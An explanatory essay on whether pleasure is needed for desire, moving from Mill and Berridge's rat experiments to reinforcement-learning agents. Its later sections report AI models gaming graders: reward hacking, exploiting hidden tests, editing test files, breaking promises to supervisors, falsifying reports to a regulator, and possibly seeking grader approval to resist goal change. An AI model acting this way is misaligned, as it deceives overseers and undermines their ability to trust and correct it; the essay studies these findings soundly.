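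| What moves her | The river recovers, but campaigning is still fun | The river is still filthy, but all the pleasure has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response habit | She carries on while the familiar cues remain. | She carries on while the familiar cues remain. |
| Desire for her own pleasure | She carries on for the fun of it. | She stops, unless she expects stopping to feel worse. |
| Desire for a clean river, maintained by pleasure | She stops. | She carries on at first, but her desire fades. |
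| A purpose that no longer needs pleasure | She stops. | She carries on. |

The flood and the official monitor make the first row unlikely. The other three can all explain why she found a new path and why she stopped when the samples became useless. We could learn something by watching what she did if the river recovered, but we would need to see her lose the pleasure to distinguish a desire that pleasure maintains from a purpose that doesn't need it. Even then, the desire might take a long time to fade.

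## Brain experiments and patients: motivation without pleasure

Neuroscientists can change how hard a rat works for something without changing how much it seems to enjoy getting it. Compared with spoiling a reward, this is closer to the ideal test, in which the campaigner would lose her pleasure and nothing else would change.

### Reading a rat's face

Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses these reactions to measure "liking", his term for the pleasure of getting something. He measures "wanting", the brain's pull towards a target, by how readily an animal approaches the target and how hard it works to get it. "Wanting" is in quotation marks because it differs from wanting in the everyday sense and need not involve a conscious goal, according to an explanation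 quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*.

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall thinking so too. If so, drugs that block dopamine should have made rats lick their lips less at sweet tastes, but the drugs made no difference. Berridge's group then studied rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of the brain that matter most for reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued anything else on their own, yet they licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that had made them ill, so their facial reactions were not just a fixed reflex.

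Raising dopamine, by contrast, made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it. In later studies, people said they wanted food or drugs less when researchers suppressed their dopamine, but liked them just as much.

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these results. They think repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact, often for years, to anything associated with the drug, so that "wanting" grows while "liking" doesn't. In one ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol problem came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

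### The electrified rod

To produce "wanting" without any pleasure, researchers tried to make rats pursue something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a virus to make cells in the rats' central amygdala respond to laser light. The amygdala helps give things their emotional importance. When the laser came on each time a rat earned one of two rewards, sugar or cocaine, the rat came to choose that reward and ignore the other. Other rats received the laser whenever they approached an electrified metal rod, and they kept going back to touch it.

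In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the rod experiment to find out which cells were responsible. The rod took up about 2% of the floor, so a rat could easily avoid it. The laser came on when a rat was within two centimetres of the rod, but the rat got a shock only if it touched it. Each session ended after 20 minutes or 20 shocks, whichever came first.

The laser had no effect in the control rats because their cells weren't sensitive to light. They averaged 1.75 shocks per session over three days. On the first day they spent about two minutes kicking bedding at the rod, as rats often do when threatened, and after that they mostly stayed away. The stimulated rats averaged about 14 shocks per session and did little kicking, and most of them chewed the rod at least once. They received about as many shocks when the laser activated only cells with a dopamine receptor called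 D1 as when it activated all types of cell. Activating either of two other types of cell didn't attract rats to the rod, though the researchers tested only a few animals this way.

Nguyen and Berridge also put a barrier the size of a shoebox between the rats and the rod. The stimulated rats climbed over it and got a shock 10 to 12 times per session on average, even though the experimenter put them back on the safe side each time. Control rats sometimes climbed over too, but they usually left the rod alone.

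The shocks seem to have hurt even with the laser on, since the stimulated rats still flinched. When the researchers left the laser off on the fourth day, contacts with the rod fell almost at once, to about 22% of the earlier level in the rats with general stimulation and under 15% in those with D1 stimulation. The rats had apparently already learned that the rod hurt. When the laser came back on the fifth day, they returned to the rod and averaged about 11 shocks.

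Enjoyment of the laser does not seem to explain why the rats put up with the shocks. Some rats would work to turn on the laser by itself, but others never did, and the rod attracted them almost as strongly. Any rat could have had the laser without the pain by sitting beside the rod and not touching it, but none settled for that. The rats also showed no special interest in a dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks, so the shocks seem to have helped make the real rod attractive. Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the stimulation creates "wanting" for whatever the brain is already reacting to strongly, whether the reaction is pleasant or unpleasant.

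Nguyen and Berridge think it more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod as a cue, much as a rat may nibble a piece of metal that signals sugar, than that they wanted to be hurt. The rats also sought out a smell and a sound that they associated with the rod. Those with D1 stimulation poked their noses into holes about 35 times when this could produce the sound, and 17 times when it could produce a sound from their home cage. However, they poked the hole that did nothing just as often, so the sound may have excited them without their having worked out how to get it.

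It is hard to believe that these rats expected to enjoy touching a rod that had already shocked them dozens of times, given how quickly they avoided it when the laser was off. A hedonist who thinks that pleasure is always the target would have to say that they did. The view that a pleasant thought moves them is easier to defend, since the laser may have made the rod *look* attractive. Lip-licking shows how much a rat enjoys a taste in its mouth, but it is little evidence of whether the rat enjoys looking forward to something.

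Even if the rats felt no pleasure, they had nothing like a fixed purpose. Their attraction to the rod lasted only as long as the laser kept renewing it, whereas a fixed purpose should have lasted through the fourth day. "Wanting" in people also tends to come in bursts. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. By contrast, the campaigner keeps working for the river even on days when nothing reminds her of it until she opens her diary.

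### What kind of state is "wanting"?

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that the separation of "wanting" from "liking" explains much about ordinary motivation. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he accepts that the two can separate, but mainly when an experiment, a drug or an addiction interferes with the dopamine system. Normally, he argues, wanting works through liking. Hunger makes food pleasant, and we eat because it is pleasant. When monkeys had eaten their fill of one food, they stopped reaching for it, and brain cells that had responded to it stopped doing so but still responded to other foods. People who had filled up on one food no longer found it pleasant, but they enjoyed an unexpected second course of something else and ate more of it.

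Rolls is right that the rod experiments show what a brain can do, which may not be what it usually does. But his evidence is about food and drink, where the state of the body changes how things taste, and wanting a clean river doesn't depend on a bodily state like hunger. He also believes that people have a reasoning system that can set different goals from those of their emotions, so his account of hunger doesn't imply that every human goal depends on pleasure.

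Carruthers raises a different doubt in an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*. He accepts that liking and "wanting" can separate, but he thinks "wanting" is a goal or an intention rather than a felt desire, in which the thing we desire seems good to us. His everyday example is playing solitaire during a day of writing. He tells himself that this is the last game, loses, and finds himself starting another. He is bored, doesn't expect to enjoy the next game or even winning it, and would quite like to get back to work.

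Carruthers thinks habit can't explain addiction, because an addict who normally injects a drug will snort it if there is no other way to take it. Addicts also become very upset when they can't get the drug, whereas people who notice a habit in time can usually stop themselves without distress. Robinson and Berridge similarly point to the ingenuity addicts show in finding money and dealers. They add that "wanting" may explain some of the behaviour that persists after outcome devaluation, which psychologists tend to attribute to habit.

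Carruthers argues that people can acquire a goal either by imagining their options and choosing the one that feels best, or directly from a cue, because the brain has stored the value of some past reward. An addict who sees a syringe may have the goal of taking the drug before imagining what it would be like. Carruthers also cites an experiment in which a shape indicated whether people should judge a word's meaning or count its syllables. They became slower and made more mistakes when another shape, flashed too briefly for them to see, signalled the wrong task. The hidden shape seems to have given them a goal without any pleasant thought. But such a goal lasts only a moment, so the experiment doesn't show that one formed this way could sustain a twenty-year campaign.

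Carruthers decided not to revise the draft after a reviewer pointed out how much it overlapped with a 2013 paper by Holton and Berridge. The draft also fits awkwardly with his more recent claim that people make all decisions by comparing valence. He could reply that someone who acquires a goal from a cue hasn't decided anything.

If he is right about "wanting", it is closer to what Mill called will than to what Mill called desire. Past pleasure would have formed it, as Mill said of the will, and it wouldn't need present pleasure to continue. But Carruthers's examples are people who act against their better judgement. They have more in common with Mill's drinker than with a person of confirmed virtue, or with the campaigner, who doesn't wish she could stop caring about the river.

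### Desire as a state of the reward system

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think that even real desire doesn't require pleasure. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, sets out their view, which they published in 2014. To desire something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. The brain constantly compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected:

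learning signal = reward received − reward expected

If the brain expected 2 units of reward and received 5, the signal is +3, and the person becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. If it expected 5 and received 2, the signal is −3, and the person becomes less likely to repeat it. If the reward is exactly as good as expected, the signal is 0 and the brain learns nothing from it.

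In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If the smile produces a positive learning signal in his brain, he desired the smile, or something it stood for, such as his partner's approval.

This definition does not include pleasure. Schroeder thinks people usually feel pleasure when the reward they expect increases, so someone who desires to do his duty will feel a little better when he sees signs that he is doing it. But the desire is a lasting feature of how the reward system is organized, and a person has it even when asleep. The campaigner could therefore desire a clean river through years when the idea gave her no pleasure, as long as her brain still treated signs of a cleaner river as rewarding. That desire would explain why she carries on, without Mill's habit of willing or Smithies's appeal to belief. Schroeder's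 theory also gives a different answer from Smithies's about the man who turns on every radio he sees. He lacks reward learning, and he might lack a desire for that reason alone.

Pober thinks desires depend on the reward the brain expects, not on the reward it receives. In his example, Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that she had wanted frogs' legs all along, or at least something that tastes like them. Pober finds it more natural to say that she acquired the desire at dinner.

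He has a better argument from timing. A desire has to move people before they get what they want, but the brain can register a reward only after it arrives. In a 1992 experiment, monkeys learned to press a lever for apple juice when a light came on. At first their dopamine cells responded to the juice, but once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light. The campaigner has never seen the river clean, so on Pober's version her desire lies in how her brain responds to signs that it might become clean, such as a good water sample.

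The two versions also disagree about addicts, whose brains predict more reward from a drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder consider this prediction faulty, so they deny that an addict takes the drug because of what he desires for its own sake. If a desire *is* a prediction of reward, as Pober thinks, Arpaly and Schroeder can't excuse the addict in this way.

The brain science behind both versions is still uncertain. Pober acknowledges that Berridge and others dispute whether the dopamine system calculates reward at all. But if the theory is roughly right, it is a problem for Garson's reinforcement hedonism, which requires pleasure to be what strengthens desires. Garson mentions dopamine as a possible common cause of pleasure and learning, but thinks the evidence isn't decisive. Berridge's experiments on rats suggest that dopamine doesn't cause pleasure, but Garson would still have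 a problem if dopamine can strengthen a desire without pleasure.

This theory ties every desire to reward, but the thing a person desires need not be reward itself. The campaigner wants a clean river, and her brain treats a clean river as the reward.

### Depression and Parkinson's disease

People with depression often suffer from anhedonia, a loss of pleasure or interest. The word can cover different problems. Someone who has stopped going to concerts may no longer enjoy music, may enjoy it once she is there but be unable to look forward to it, or may look forward to it but still not buy a ticket. To distinguish these, a researcher would have to ask her before the concert what she expected, record whether she went, and ask how she felt during it. Mill, in his depression, seems to have stopped both enjoying things and looking forward to them.

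Some people who appear to have lost pleasure have instead lost motivation. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, describes animals with altered dopamine receptors that were less willing to work for a reward but still "liked" it. Robinson and Berridge report a similar pattern in Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine. Patients whom doctors had considered anhedonic gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were too apathetic to seek out such things.

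These patients feel pleasure but have little motivation. Mill needs the opposite case, people who are motivated without pleasure. Schroeder has argued that in mild depression people's pleasure often fades more than their desires do. That seems plausible, and if it is true, there should be many depressed people who pursue things they no longer enjoy. A depressed father who still gets up to make his children's breakfast may be one of them. But he may expect to feel worse if they go to school hungry, so we would need to know what he expects as well as what he feels.

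The treatment of Parkinson's disease provides more direct evidence. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, a medication that the brain turns into dopamine, and may visit several neurologists to get it. Their craving can continue or even grow just after a dose, although doctors first assumed that these patients were trying to escape withdrawal. In one brain-imaging study, patients whose brains released more dopamine in response to L-dopa reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but not liking it more.

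Garson thinks such patients are at least a problem for inferential hedonism, because some of them don't greatly enjoy the medication and may realize this. But Robinson and Berridge say only that these patients don't necessarily like it *more* than other patients do. A person who gets a little pleasure from a drug, or expects it to help him move, still has something to look forward to. The patients' behaviour is better evidence that the strength of a desire doesn't depend on how much pleasure a person gets. Mill could still reply that his rule is about the *idea* of a thing, and that the idea of the next dose may be very pleasant.

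### People who cannot begin

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can leave people almost unable to start anything. Doctors call this auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a case report from 2019, people with this condition hardly move or speak on their own initiative, lose interest in what used to motivate them, and describe their minds as empty. They can act when someone prompts them, but the effect soon wears off. Studies that followed such patients over time found little recovery.

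They resemble the rats without dopamine, which enjoyed sugar but never looked for it. Some Parkinson's patients have a similar form of apathy. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* attributes this apathy to a weakened link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it, not to a failure to respond emotionally.

It can be hard to tell whether people have stopped valuing things or can no longer act on what they value. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes a study of people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often changes personality. The researchers furnished a room with each person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music, but the patients still explored little. There is good evidence that this disease damages people's ability to value rewards. In auto-activation deficit,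 the main problem seems to be acting on what they value.

Long-held purposes may partly survive such injuries. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (2020) describes people with adynamia, a lack of drive after brain damage. They often talk about their plans and goals and know what they want to do, but can't get started. If Mill is right that the will is the active side of the mind, they have kept their desires but lost much of their will. This supports his claim that desire and will are different, although his own examples are of people whose will outlasts their desire.

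It is less clear that a purpose survives between prompts in people who describe their minds as empty. Suppose the campaigner had such an injury and a friend told her, "Do something, anything you like." If she reached for the river file, we could reasonably conclude that she still had her purpose and had only needed prompting to act on it. If she did nothing until her friend suggested the file, and would have folded napkins just as readily if asked, she would be following her friend's purpose, not her own.

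These patients also show that a fixed purpose depends on much besides pleasure and conviction. Someone can believe in a cause, and perhaps still enjoy the thought of its success, but sit in a chair all day and do nothing to advance it.

### Has anyone wanted something without expecting any pleasure?

Garson wrote in 2016, relying on what Berridge had told him, that there was no well-documented example of a person who strongly desired something while expecting no pleasure from it at all. Schroeder and some colleagues had already concluded from neuroscience that hedonism was false, but Garson thought this went too far. Separate brain mechanisms for "wanting" and "liking" make such a person possible, but they don't show that one exists.

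Eight years later, Robinson and Berridge went only slightly further, writing that "wanting" something one doesn't like "may be possible" in a few extreme cases of addiction. Their most vivid evidence was still the rats with the electrified rod.

In one study, cocaine users could press two buttons, one of which delivered a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They insisted that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they were trying both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. These users apparently expected no pleasure from the drug, but they also weren't aware of wanting it, so they don't have the strong desire that Garson is looking for.

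Patients with electrodes in their brains come closer. In studies from 1972 and 1986, patients who could press a button to stimulate an area deep in the brain did so almost continually. Carruthers reports that they showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly felt an urge to press again, without expecting any pleasure. But this is how later reviewers interpreted the cases. Berridge, who reviewed them in 2008, evidently didn't think they were well enough documented to mention to Garson as counterexamples.

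Healthy people can also do things they expect to dislike. Nguyen and Berridge mention an experiment in which volunteers felt an electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left them alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave the same shock. Several pressed it once or twice, and one person pressed it 190 times. However, they may have pressed it to interrupt their boredom, which is also unpleasant.

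Garson's remark therefore still seems true. The hedonist can say that the electrode patients, like many addicts, act to relieve an urge, and relief from something unpleasant counts as a hedonistic motive. So people with overpowering urges are poor test cases, however little they enjoy what they pursue. The campaigner would be a better test case if she went to the river without craving to go or dreading staying at home.

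## Artificial agents: does training by reward make reward the goal?

People who strongly want something but expect no pleasure from it are hard to find. Artificial agents may seem like an easy substitute, because engineers can train them to pursue things without, as far as anyone knows, giving them feelings. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and a training procedure uses a number called the reward to make some of them more likely. The reward can change what the agent does without being the agent's goal, though textbooks often describe the agent as trying to maximize its reward, much as psychological hedonists describe people as trying to maximize their pleasure.

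### How a number changes behaviour

Suppose engineers are training a robot to put litter in a bin. Whenever the robot finds litter, it either bins it or leaves it. One stored score determines how likely it is to bin the litter:

probability of binning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

At a score of 0, the probability is 50%. Each time the robot bins something, the engineers send a reward of 1, and the training procedure raises the score:

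new score = old score + reward × (1 − probability of binning)

The first success raises the score from 0 to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The second raises them to 0.88 and 71%, and the third to 1.17 and 76%. If the robot leaves the litter, the reward is 0 and the score stays the same.

Researchers call the rule that links situations to actions a policy. This robot's policy contains only the score. The robot doesn't sense or predict the reward, and it would keep binning litter 76% of the time if the engineers disconnected the reward. A modern system's policy contains billions of numbers, which may come to represent the reward, but the training procedure doesn't require them to.

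In this example, reward forms a tendency but doesn't have to maintain it. If the engineers keep the training procedure running but stop sending rewards, the score doesn't fall, because each change is proportional to the reward, which is now 0. Many procedures instead use the difference between the reward and the expected reward, like the learning signal in Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire. If the robot's expected reward were 0.76 and it got nothing, its score would fall from 1.17 to 0.99 and the probability to 73%. The tendency would keep weakening as long as the reward was less than expected. So engineers can build an agent whose habits outlast their reward, as Mill thought people's could, or one whose habits fade without it, as Garson's reinforcement hedonist would expect, but we can't infer from either agent how people work.

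### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained in this way generally won't have reward as their main goal. His example is eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "it would be fun to see my friends" or "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts are about friends and pizza, not reward. You become more inclined to act for the sake of reward only if you were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

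The litter robot might become clever enough to understand that it could press its own reward button. Its training has strengthened whatever leads to litter ending up in bins. If it pressed the button, it would come to care about pressing it and would pick up less litter. Turner thinks this gives the robot a reason to leave the button alone, and that people often avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

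Turner argues that training can select agents that get a lot of reward without making reward their goal. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when litter goes into the bin, an agent that wants tidy streets does as well in training as one that wants reward.

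Turner proposes separating the two by offering an agent a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. He calls the agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward. The test resembles Nozick's experience machine and has a similar weakness, because an agent's choice means little unless it understands the options. The robot with a single score would ignore the button, but only because its policy cannot take the button into account.

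Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He admits that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals. So even if he is right about artificial agents, it doesn't follow that people have goals other than pleasure.

### Agents that do plan for reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly, as it did with the robot, without giving the agent a model of the world to plan with. Some other agents clearly aim at predicted reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, is rewarded for winning, and it searches through possible moves and favours those it estimates are most likely to lead to a win. Turner's test is hard to apply to AlphaZero because the reward only records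 whether the program has won.

Critics add that model-free training can produce an agent that keeps track of reward. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose left. If the engineers stop training it and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left, like a rat with a stimulus-response habit. But if they give another network a record of its past rewards and train it while the reward switches back and forth between the levers, it can learn to try the other lever after a few failures, and it will still do this after training ends. This is a good objection to any general claim about model-free training, because what an agent learns to pursue depends on what it can observe and on the problems it has to solve.

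Another reply is that reward measures an agent's success even when the agent is pursuing something else. An agent that never stops learning has to choose between doing what has worked so far and trying something that might work better, and it needs a common measure to make that choice. This is plausible, but a signal can change an agent's goals without being one of them. In Dickinson and Balleine's theory, nausea changes how much a rat wants sugar water, but it doesn't follow that the rat only ever wanted to avoid nausea.

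### The coin at the end of the level

Early experiments with simple video games showed that agents can learn a goal that nobody intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

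Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents could find coins anywhere after training in which the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level.

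In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) later found signs that the internal state of an agent like this doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent was not pursuing the coin even before it was moved, because it had never learned to tell coins apart from the scenery.

Langosco and colleagues' agent also had a separate part that predicted future reward, and the training procedure used these predictions to improve the agent's choices. The prediction was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the predicted reward then fell.

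This looks a little like Mill's person of fixed purpose, who persists when the expected pleasure has gone. But the part of the agent that chose its actions didn't use the predictions, so the agent had nothing to resist. Running to the right is also a very simple thing to pursue. The agent may therefore be closer to Mill's absent-minded walker than to his person of fixed purpose. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can behave competently without aiming at its reward or at the thing its designers rewarded.

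In another of their games, the agent behaved more like Mill's miser. It earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it already had.

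### Treating a means as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a similar mistake that arises when the reward itself is wrong. Engineers often use a computer to infer a reward from people's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. The usual methods can't distinguish these two cases, so the reward they infer for vegetables tends to include some of the value of the health that Alice expects to follow.

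The researchers describe a world with three states to show how much harm this can do. The agent begins in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. The other two states are the means, which has a reward of −1 because reaching the goal takes some effort, and the end, which has a large reward. At each step the agent can stay or try to move on, but it rarely succeeds in leaving the ordinary state. From the means it can always reach the end, and from the end it always returns to the ordinary state.

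Suppose the end gives a reward of 100 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1% chance of success. An agent that keeps moving spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 in 102 steps, about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the means is mistakenly 5 instead of −1.

| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
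|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Reaches the means and stays there | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes the learned reward will stay at the means forever, which is the worst it could do under the true reward.

A mistake of this size is easy to make because the means is only one step from the end, so being there is almost as promising as having arrived. In terms of the future reward a well-run agent can expect, the means is worth about 97 more than the ordinary state, and the end about 99 more. A learned reward made up of 95% true reward and 5% expected future reward would give the means about 3.9, and anything much above 1 would trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that even very slight mixing traps the agent if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to get back to.

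They find the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If it were rewarded each time a patient put off washing for a minute, it might get the most reward by having patients do this again and again without ever curing them.

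The trapped agent resembles Mill's miser, except that its reward made the means an end from the start. The agent with the keys is a better comparison, because it was rewarded only for the chests but learned to pursue the keys anyway. The miser enjoys having money, but nothing in these experiments suggests that either agent enjoyed anything.

Rewarding a means doesn't always cause trouble. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself each time she beats her time from the day before. If she doesn't also penalize herself for getting slower, she can earn the most by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. She can prevent this by taking away as much for backsliding as she gives for progress. Mill's educators could face the same problem, since a child who is praised every time she owns up to breaking something could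 get the most praise by breaking more things.

### What cheating shows

Companies now train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by reinforcement learning. For example, an automatic grader might reward a model when a program it wrote passes a set of tests. Some models learn to cheat, perhaps by writing a program that contains the expected answers and fails on any other input. Researchers call this reward hacking.

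*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from METR, which evaluates AI models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Such rates depend on how researchers define and detect cheating. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses another language model as a monitor and treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

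Turner argues that a model can cheat for a high score without wanting the score. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way of passing the tests, and passing tests may be all that it has learned to pursue. The case would be different if the model tried to change the reward number itself, for its own sake. If a model writes in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward", we still can't tell from those words alone whether it wants reward for its own sake. It may be using a loose expression for doing well, imitating what people have written about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

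Turner is right about this, but a low rate of cheating is just as ambiguous. A model that rarely cheats might aim to do what people ask, or it might aim at reward and have learned that cheating usually loses it.

Turner has also changed his mind about one part of his original argument. In 2022 he thought an agent would learn to care about other things before it had any idea of reward. Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that further training can strengthen. He now thinks it more likely that a model could come to aim at reward, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward its main goal.

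### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the two against each other. They worked at Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and at OpenAI. Their method has three steps:

1. Make two copies of a model.
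2. Train one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. Train the other copy on documents that swap these preferences.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers could have put the same information in the task instructions, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or realized it was being tested. They also made sure the documents described only what the grader and the leaders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

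In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
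|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version's. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Training made comparatively little difference when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and company leaders, so the late version wasn't just better at absorbing whatever it read.

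Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. The AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave each trained model and its original version a choice between two ways of writing a list. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than that one way of cheating.

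This is a serious difficulty for the view that reward shapes behaviour without ever becoming a goal. The late version of o3 usually left its coding task unfinished when it believed that the grader would reward honesty, which comes close to choosing reward without the task. This isn't quite Turner's test, because a model might also value honesty itself. After reading the documents, both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general.

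Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic research on Claude Fable 5, which found internal activity that distinguished tasks where cheating was easier from tasks where it was harder. When researchers counteracted the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. At least some language models are therefore very unlike the litter robot, because they represent the process that rewards them and use that representation.

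Still, none of this shows that reward is a terminal goal. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake. It might also seek approval to prevent further training from changing goals it already has, as an official might flatter a new boss to save a project. The two models would behave alike in these experiments, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge.

To test whether a model wants approval only as a means, researchers could convince it that the grader's verdict no longer affects its training or anything else. If it does want approval only as a means, it should lose interest. Researchers would also need to repeat the work on other models, since the evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single training run.

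### Can one number express every goal?

Some researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward. This is a claim about how goals can be described, so an agent might fit the description without knowing anything about its reward.

Abel and Ho explain a proof from 2021 that the simplest kind of reward, which depends only on the present situation, can't express every goal. Suppose a robot may open two doors with either hand, as long as it uses the same hand for both. If L1 and R1 are the rewards for using the left or right hand on the first door, and L2 and R2 are the rewards for the second, the acceptable totals are L1 + L2 and R1 + R2, and the unacceptable ones are L1 + R2 and R1 + L2. The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be higher than the unacceptable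 ones. A reward that also depended on which hand the robot had used on the first door would solve the problem.

A later proof established, for a more general setting, exactly which preferences this kind of reward can capture. The preferences must satisfy five conditions, and Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate two of them. One is completeness, which requires that an agent can compare any two outcomes. They say that grass and grasshoppers succeed in such different ways that ranking them makes no sense. That may be true of evolution, but it doesn't show that any particular grasshopper has goals it can't compare.

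Their argument about independence is better. Independence requires that if an agent prefers one option to another, it keeps that preference when each is mixed equally with a third. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but must keep its average risk of death below a limit of just over 10%. Foraging brings 8 units of food at a risk of 20%, while hiding brings no food and no risk. Foraging all the time is too dangerous, so the animal prefers hiding. But foraging half the time brings 4 units at a risk of 10%, which is better than hiding all the time. Mixing both options equally with hiding has reversed the preference. No reward can produce this result if the animal maximizes its average reward, because the average for a mixture always lies between the averages for its parts.

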